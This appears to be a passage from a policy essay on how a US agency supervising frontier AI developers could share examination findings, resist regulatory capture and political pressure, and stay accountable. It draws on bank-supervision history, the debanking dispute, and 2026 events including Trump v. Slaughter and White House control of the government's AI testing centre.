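Congress needs to see more than the public does because it has to judge the agency as well as the developers. The Freedom of Information Act's exemptions do not allow an agency to withhold information from Congress, but a member without a committee's backing often cannot compel an answer in practice, as Toomey discovered. The statute should give both the chair and the senior opposition member of named committees the right to see examination reports. They could be limited to reading the most sensitive parts in a secure room, without taking copies. Because this access increases the risk of a leak, it should exclude weights, training methods and details of unrepaired flaws, which legislators don't need in order to judge whether officials acted properly.

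Other regulators sometimes need supervisory information quickly. When bank agencies share data with the antitrust authorities, the law keeps the data confidential and preserves any legal privilege. A recipient must give the supplying agency written notice before passing the data on, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 12, §1828b*. An AI agency could use the same rule with bank, health and energy regulators. The OCC's proposal would make a bank give 15 days' notice before sharing supervisory information with the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, and 30 days' notice before sharing it with other agencies. Those periods would be too long for a flaw that attackers could exploit within a day, so an AI statute would need an emergency exception.

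Deciding what to share with prosecutors is harder. If staff expect everything they tell an examiner to reach a prosecutor, they will bring a lawyer and say little. But a promise never to refer a crime would be indefensible. The agency could refer any evidence of serious crimes it comes across and require prosecutors to use ordinary legal process to get anything more.

Sharing information with foreign governments can help both sides, since a model that escapes its developer's control may do damage in another country. Under *12 USC 3109*, American bank agencies must, where necessary, get a foreign authority to agree to keep information confidential before disclosing it. They can also withhold much of what they receive from foreign authorities, though not from authorised congressional committees or from a court in a case brought by the US government, as PolicyRisk explains. Article 78 permits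 the EU to exchange confidential information with countries that have suitable confidentiality agreements.

A foreign government that signs a confidentiality agreement may still have weak computer security, or may want its own developers to catch up. If a government can protect the information, an American agency should readily share warnings about incidents and flaws with it, as well as the tests that revealed them. The agency should leave details of training methods with the developer. A foreign supervisor that needs to understand a method can send an expert to read about it there, on the same terms as an American examiner.

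## Keeping supervisors independent and accountable

When examiners keep most of their findings confidential, the public may not notice if they become too deferential to the companies they oversee. The public may also not notice if examiners, or the politicians above them, use supervisory powers to punish a company or to get something from it that no legislature approved. A safeguard against one of these failures can make the other more likely. For example, an official whom nobody can dismiss can more easily resist political pressure, but she can also keep her job long after she stops asking companies difficult questions.

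### Careers and shared outlook

Wills thinks the risk of regulatory capture is greatest where companies pay much more than the government does and know much more about the technology. Higher pay gives an examiner who hopes to work for a developer a reason not to annoy it. Even an examiner who never wants a job there may come to see the risks as the developer's engineers do if she learned most of what she knows about AI from them. The law professor James Kwak calls this second effect "cultural capture" and traces it to officials' sense of belonging to the same group as the people they regulate, their respect for those people's status, and their personal relationships with them.

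The New York Fed found a good deal of cultural capture among its own staff after the 2008 crisis. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor and former banker, to review how it had supervised banks. Beim reported that staff were afraid to contradict their superiors, that the search for consensus weakened their findings, and that many thought supervisors had deferred too much to banks. One employee said he had seen "the capture set in" within three weeks on the job. These interviews are evidence of what staff believed, but not of how much harm the deference did. However, the New York Fed commissioned the review itself and had no reason to exaggerate the problem.

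Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up. In 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with experience in bank compliance, and assigned her to Goldman Sachs. The Fed dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and in September 2014 the investigative newsroom ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published extracts.

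Some of the recordings concern a deal in which Goldman temporarily held shares belonging to the Spanish bank Santander, which helped Santander meet a capital requirement. The senior New York Fed official at Goldman thought the deal was legal but "shady". His team questioned Goldman about it, but one colleague later worried that pressing too hard would discourage the bank from disclosing such things in future. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Federal Reserve's guidance. Her superior pressed her to change that conclusion because the bank had some kind of policy.

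The New York Fed rejected her allegations and said it had fired her for poor performance. A federal judge dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right about Goldman. The statute she relied on protects examiners who report breaches of a law or regulation, and the judge held that the Federal Reserve's guidance was neither.

These extracts were chosen from one side's recordings, and a senior official is entitled to overrule a new examiner. The extracts show officials hesitating to act because they valued the flow of information so much, but do not show that anyone was hoping for a job at Goldman. Any supervisor who depends on a company's cooperation will feel the same temptation to hold back.

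The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the defences of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) against regulatory capture at large banks in January 2019. It found that the agency had many sensible policies, but also weaknesses in how it documented supervisory decisions and managed conflicts of interest. It did not accuse any examiner of capture. If examiners drop a finding after meeting the bank and don't record why, a reviewer cannot tell whether the bank persuaded them or wore them down. Examiners of AI developers face the same difficulty when executives settle a safety question without a written record.

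### What the revolving door does

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used the public CVs of US bank regulators to test the common assumption that officials go easy on companies in the hope of a better-paid job. More people left regulation for the private sector when enforcement was intense, and more people joined the regulators at those times too. If the assumption described the main pattern, one might expect banks to hire more regulators when enforcement was light.

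The study's results fit a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which strict and complicated rules make a regulator's knowledge more valuable to banks, so an ambitious examiner may gain by being demanding. If so, examiners have less reason to go easy on banks, but officials have a reason to prefer rules that only they understand. The study also found that regulators lose the most staff to the private sector during booms and have particular trouble keeping the better educated. They are therefore short of good people when banks tend to take more risk.

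Agarwal and colleagues compared state and federal bank examiners and also found no evidence that revolving doors explained the states' leniency. State examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, which resembles a shared outlook more than bribery.

However, an agency can be strict on average while one examiner does a favour for one company. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found evidence of such favours among US patent examiners, who granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Former officials can also do harm even if no one was lenient. In 2014 a former New York Fed examiner who had moved to Goldman obtained confidential supervisory documents from a former colleague. Both men pleaded guilty, and Goldman paid $50 million to New York's financial regulator and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve.

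The schooling effect should be strong in AI, since developers need people who can test models and will probably hire a good tester even if she was a strict examiner. But an AI examiner has more to lose than a bank examiner by offending a company she supervises. If she offends one of six developers, she loses a sixth of the best-paying employers in her field, and possibly more if executives at the other five hear about it, while a bank examiner who offends one bank can still work for thousands of others.

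### What the remedies cost

Most remedies for regulatory capture depend on having many experts who work for neither the government nor the regulated companies. AI has very few such experts, so the most practical remedies are those that need few extra people.

The more often examiners rotate between developers, the more of their time they spend learning. An examiner who needs six months to understand a developer would spend a tenth of her time learning if she moved every five years, and a quarter if she moved every two. Rotation weakens her attachment to one company, but it does less to change an outlook that all the companies share, because she moves from one group of AI engineers to another. An agency could also send examiners to work for a few months with people who would have to deal with an accident, such as hospital security teams or public health officials. The agency would have fewer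 examiners during that time, but they would return with a different idea of what counts as an acceptable risk.

Federal law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they oversaw until a year after they leave. A one-year ban limited to a single AI developer would be easy to evade, since the examiner could join a rival. A ban covering all six developers would exclude examiners from most of the best jobs in their field, and few good applicants would accept that without pay. The agency could pay departing examiners their salaries for the year. If 15 examiners earning $300,000 left each year, this would cost a tolerable $4.5 million annually. The year off would also give their knowledge of training methods time to become outdated.

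The agency would recruit some staff from the developers, and some of these recruits would own shares worth more than they would earn in a whole career in government. They should have to sell their shares before they join. Barring them from examining their former employer is not enough, because an examiner with shares in one developer gains when the agency is hard on that developer's rivals. Recruits who cannot sell could still explain the technology to examiners, but should have no say in findings.

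Horizontal reviews, which compare practices across companies, remain workable when experts are scarce because the agency can run them with its existing staff. They require an examiner who has grown used to one company's habits to explain why the other five do things differently. However, these reviews take up the companies' time and can push them all towards the same methods. They also cannot reveal a mistake that all six companies and the examiners share.

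Two AI agencies with overlapping authority would in theory be a stronger check than one, because a company would have to capture both. But they would compete for the same few specialists. Overlap also does harm when companies can choose between supervisors. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, changed its charter and moved from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being more accommodating. Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision after the financial crisis.

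The Office of Thrift Supervision also depended on fees from the institutions it supervised, and the largest, Washington Mutual, supplied 12 to 15 per cent of its fee income before failing in 2008. Six AI developers paying equal fees would each supply about 17 per cent. Relying on fees is dangerous mainly because a company may be able to take its fees to another supervisor, so the legislature should set the fee by formula and give companies no choice of supervisor. An agency still needs industry fees, or some other steady income, to pay salaries that compete at all with the developers'. Even then, its pay will not match the market. Wills suggests that an agency can also attract talented people by offering public service and real decision-making authority, which probably works for some of them for a few years.

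Outside review of a supervisor needs only a few people. The International Monetary Fund periodically sends teams to assess countries' bank supervisors against common standards. A similar team for AI could include testers from allied governments, who are among the few experts who don't work for an American developer. The team would read a sample of closed findings, especially those that examiners had dropped after meeting a company. This would give more people access to sensitive files, and a visit every few years would come too late to correct most mistakes.

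### Reputation risk and the closing of bank accounts

The long dispute over "debanking", the closing of customers' accounts for reasons largely unrelated to ordinary banking risk, concerns the opposite failure. In 2011 the FDIC published examples of merchants it associated with higher risk, which included gun dealers and payday lenders alongside Ponzi schemes. In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, which investigated banks that processed payments for fraudulent merchants. Some payday lenders then lost their bank accounts and sued the agencies in 2014, alleging that examiners had privately pressed banks to drop them by invoking "reputation risk".

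The FDIC's inspector general reported in 2015 that the agency had played an inconsequential role in the operation, and found no evidence that it had used the list to target banks. But the list had led some bank executives to believe that the FDIC wanted them to avoid those customers. By then the FDIC had withdrawn the list and told examiners to put any recommendation to close an account in writing. When the FDIC settled the lawsuit in 2019, it acknowledged that some employees had acted inconsistently with its policies towards payday lenders.

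Outsiders cannot tell how many accounts banks closed because of such pressure. A bank may also drop a customer because checking the customer's payments costs more than the account earns, or because it suspects money laundering. If it has reported a suspicion, the law forbids it to say so. Neither the businesses that alleged a campaign nor the officials who denied one could prove their claim from public records. The argument resumed a few years later over the FDIC's confidential letters about cryptocurrency.

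The agencies have since abandoned the concept of reputation risk. The OCC and the FDIC moved to stop using it in examinations in March 2025, and the Federal Reserve followed in June. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed a rule that would bar them from criticising a bank over reputation risk or pressing it to close an account because of a customer's politics, religion or lawful business. In June 2026 the agencies deleted references to reputation risk from joint documents.

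This was a reasonable response, although bad publicity can hurt a bank and examiners now find it harder to raise that risk. But supervisors can also press banks to keep customers. An executive order of August 2025 told regulators to find banks that had closed accounts for political or religious reasons and take action against them, including fines if appropriate. Some banks may deserve that, but private pressure to keep a customer still puts a bank in much the same position as private pressure to drop one.

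Reputation risk was easy to use for informal pressure because nobody could say what would disprove a claim of it. An AI statute that let examiners act on "social harm" or threats to "public trust" would repeat the mistake, because an official who disliked a model's answers about an election could describe them in either of those terms.

### Who directs the government's testers

The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), shows how closely the White House can oversee such testing without any change in the law. On 12 October 2026 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads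 the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help run the centre. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made it necessary to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes AI decisions.

In November an Associated Press investigation, published as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

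The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It pointed instead to the AI task force and the risk report from the president's science advisers, and promised continued American leadership.

None of this proves that anyone has changed a test result. The defenders also have a point about money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and roughly a quarter of the lowest estimate for examining six developers. But the centre was already in a poor position to resist pressure. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been acting director since. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Ending publication matters more than the new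 reporting line, because outsiders could have compared the reports with what the White House said about a model.

The centre never had much legal independence, because it is part of a department whose secretary the president can dismiss at will. The UK's AI Security Institute is also part of a government ministry, so a British minister could bring it under closer control in the same way.

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. The request was meant to ensure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter reason: "Because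 they're American companies". By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately responded to Reuters' questions about either report.

The security reason for the request is serious. A model that can find flaws in widely used software may find them in American government systems, and officials would naturally want to fix those first. But the request delayed a better-funded tester in favour of a weaker one. It had no statute behind it, no published reasons and no time limit, and the public learned of it through a leak. A company that disagreed could only refuse and hope that the government would not hold the refusal against it. A written rule could keep the useful part of the request by giving American testers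 a head start of, say, ten days, after which the developer could share the model with any approved ally.

### Presidential control after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) leaves Congress almost no room to protect an AI supervisor by creating a commission whose members the president can dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for him 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect commissioners in this way.

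The Court reasoned that officials who exercise the president's power must answer to him, so that voters know whom to blame. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists three activities that the Court treated as executive power: making binding rules for private parties, deciding cases within the agency, and suing in the government's name. A useful AI supervisor would do at least one of these.

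The ruling also weakens the agencies that someone designing a supervisor for AI developers would be most likely to copy. *New Supreme Court ruling creates streamlined path for President Trump* (Gargano, 2026) describes a direct effect on the FDIC. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the dissenting justices named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies whose leaders the president could now dismiss without cause.

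The Federal Reserve is the exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four, the Court accepted that the president needs cause to remove a Federal Reserve governor, and must give notice and a chance to respond. As Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) points out, the Court added that Congress may not give the Federal Reserve further regulatory powers that are "attenuated from monetary policy". Inspecting weapons tests at an AI company has almost no connection to monetary policy, so Congress probably could not assign that work to the Federal Reserve. Justice Barrett asked in her dissent whether all of the Federal Reserve's existing regulatory powers are connected closely enough to monetary policy, so even its supervision of banks may face a challenge.

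The majority's argument has some force, because officials who can stop a training run worth billions of dollars should answer to somebody voters can remove. But the president also negotiates voluntary accords with these companies, buys their products and may want a favour from them. He can properly set the agency's priorities, but he should not be able to decide the outcome of a single company's examination by calling the agency.

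Congress can still make such interference harder. The Congressional Research Service suggests Senate confirmation, quorums (minimum numbers of members who must be present) and votes that require more than a bare majority. On a five-member commission with three members from the president's party, a rule requiring four votes would give the minority a veto. But the president could dismiss the two minority members and leave their seats empty, and the commission could then decide nothing. That would hinder a president who wanted to punish a developer but help one who wanted to leave developers alone. So the agency's career staff should be able to order a short emergency restriction without a vote and need the commission's approval only to extend it.

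Banking law has two further devices. The Treasury secretary may not intervene in a matter before the Comptroller of the Currency, and a president who removes the Comptroller must tell the Senate why. Neither stops a determined president, and a court might now look sceptically at the first. But both make interference more visible. The ruling leaves open how far Congress can protect lower officials and civil servants, so a statute should not depend entirely on examiners' job security. (It concerns only the federal government. A state could still give its own AI supervisor a protected term if its constitution allowed.)

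### Reasons, appeals and expiry dates

Procedural safeguards are more likely to survive in court than job protections for supervisors. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies.

The most useful limit on a supervisor is a narrow purpose. Wills warns that its remit tends to grow into areas that other regulators handle better. The statute could list the dangers it covers, such as biological weapons, major cyberattacks, theft of model weights and loss of control, and bar the agency from acting on a model's political opinions or a customer's lawful business. Examiners would then sometimes find a real problem outside that list, such as discrimination in hiring, and have to refer it to another agency.

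When examiners demand that a company change a practice, they should give written reasons that identify the danger, the evidence and the statutory provision. Oral requests should have no force, and the company should be free to report them to the agency's appeals office. The agency should also have to record why it dropped a finding. Companies would lose some of the quick, informal advice they find helpful, but examiners could still give advice as long as nobody could later treat it as an order.

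Banks have had a right of appeal inside each agency since 1994, when Congress also required safeguards against retaliation. Julie Andersen Hill's *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong* (2015) found that banks seldom appeal and win even less often, perhaps because they have to keep dealing with their examiners afterwards. Who hears appeals has also changed with the agencies' leadership. The FDIC gave appeals to an independent office in 2021, returned them to a committee drawn from its own leadership in 2022, and in 2025 proposed bringing the office back. Congress should specify in the statute who hears appeals. If the hypothetical developer appealed the limit of 20 users, a panel that had no part in the examination could hear the case within ten days. The limit would stay in force meanwhile, because the model might be dangerous.

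Company appeals, like the disclosures that Hagerty proposed, correct only decisions that are too harsh, so the agency's staff need a way to challenge decisions that are too lenient. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets its staff file a formal dissent from a decision and requires a written answer. An AI agency should do the same. It should also protect examiners who report unsound practices as well as breaches of law, a protection that would have covered Segarra's complaint. If the head of the examination team closed a finding too early, one of the model testers could then put her objection on record without resorting to secret tapes.

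Courts can review formal orders against banks but have been reluctant to review ratings and private findings. In *Builders Bank v. FDIC* (2017), the federal appeals court in Chicago thought that judges could not review how much capital a regulator requires, and left open whether they could review other parts of a rating. British financial firms have a stronger right, since they can challenge many regulatory decisions before a tribunal that may consider new evidence. For AI, any order that restricts a model should be open to court review. Even a judge who cannot easily assess whether a weapons test was sound can decide whether the agency stayed within its purpose and answered the company's evidence. Courts could also hear objections to document demands, to avoid relying on administrative law judges, whose protection from dismissal is uncertain after *Slaughter*.

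Somebody outside the agency also has to check for favouritism in either direction. Inspectors general do this for most federal agencies, but the president can remove them. In January 2025 he dismissed about 17. A federal judge later held that he had broken the law by not giving Congress notice and reasons, but she did not reinstate them. The GAO would be a safer main reviewer because it answers to Congress. It already has legal access to the bank agencies' files, under strict confidentiality rules, and an AI statute could give it the same access to examination records.

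The agency's annual report to Congress should state how many examinations the agency conducted, how many findings it dropped after hearing from the company, and how often senior officials overruled examiners. It should also list every contact from the White House or a member of Congress about a named developer. A president might resist that last requirement as an intrusion on confidential advice, so Congress might have to accept a log that gives only the date and subject of each conversation.

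Expiry dates would force officials to reconsider restrictions. An emergency restriction could lapse after 14 days unless the commission extended it, and any longer restriction after 90 days unless the agency gave fresh reasons. The statute could expire after five years, because training methods and the list of leading developers will probably have changed by then. But a fixed date would also give the companies a deadline to lobby towards, and a divided Congress could end supervision by failing to agree on renewal. A safer version would let the power to impose new restrictions lapse after five years but keep the right to inspect, so that Congress could still find out what developers were doing while it debated what to do next.
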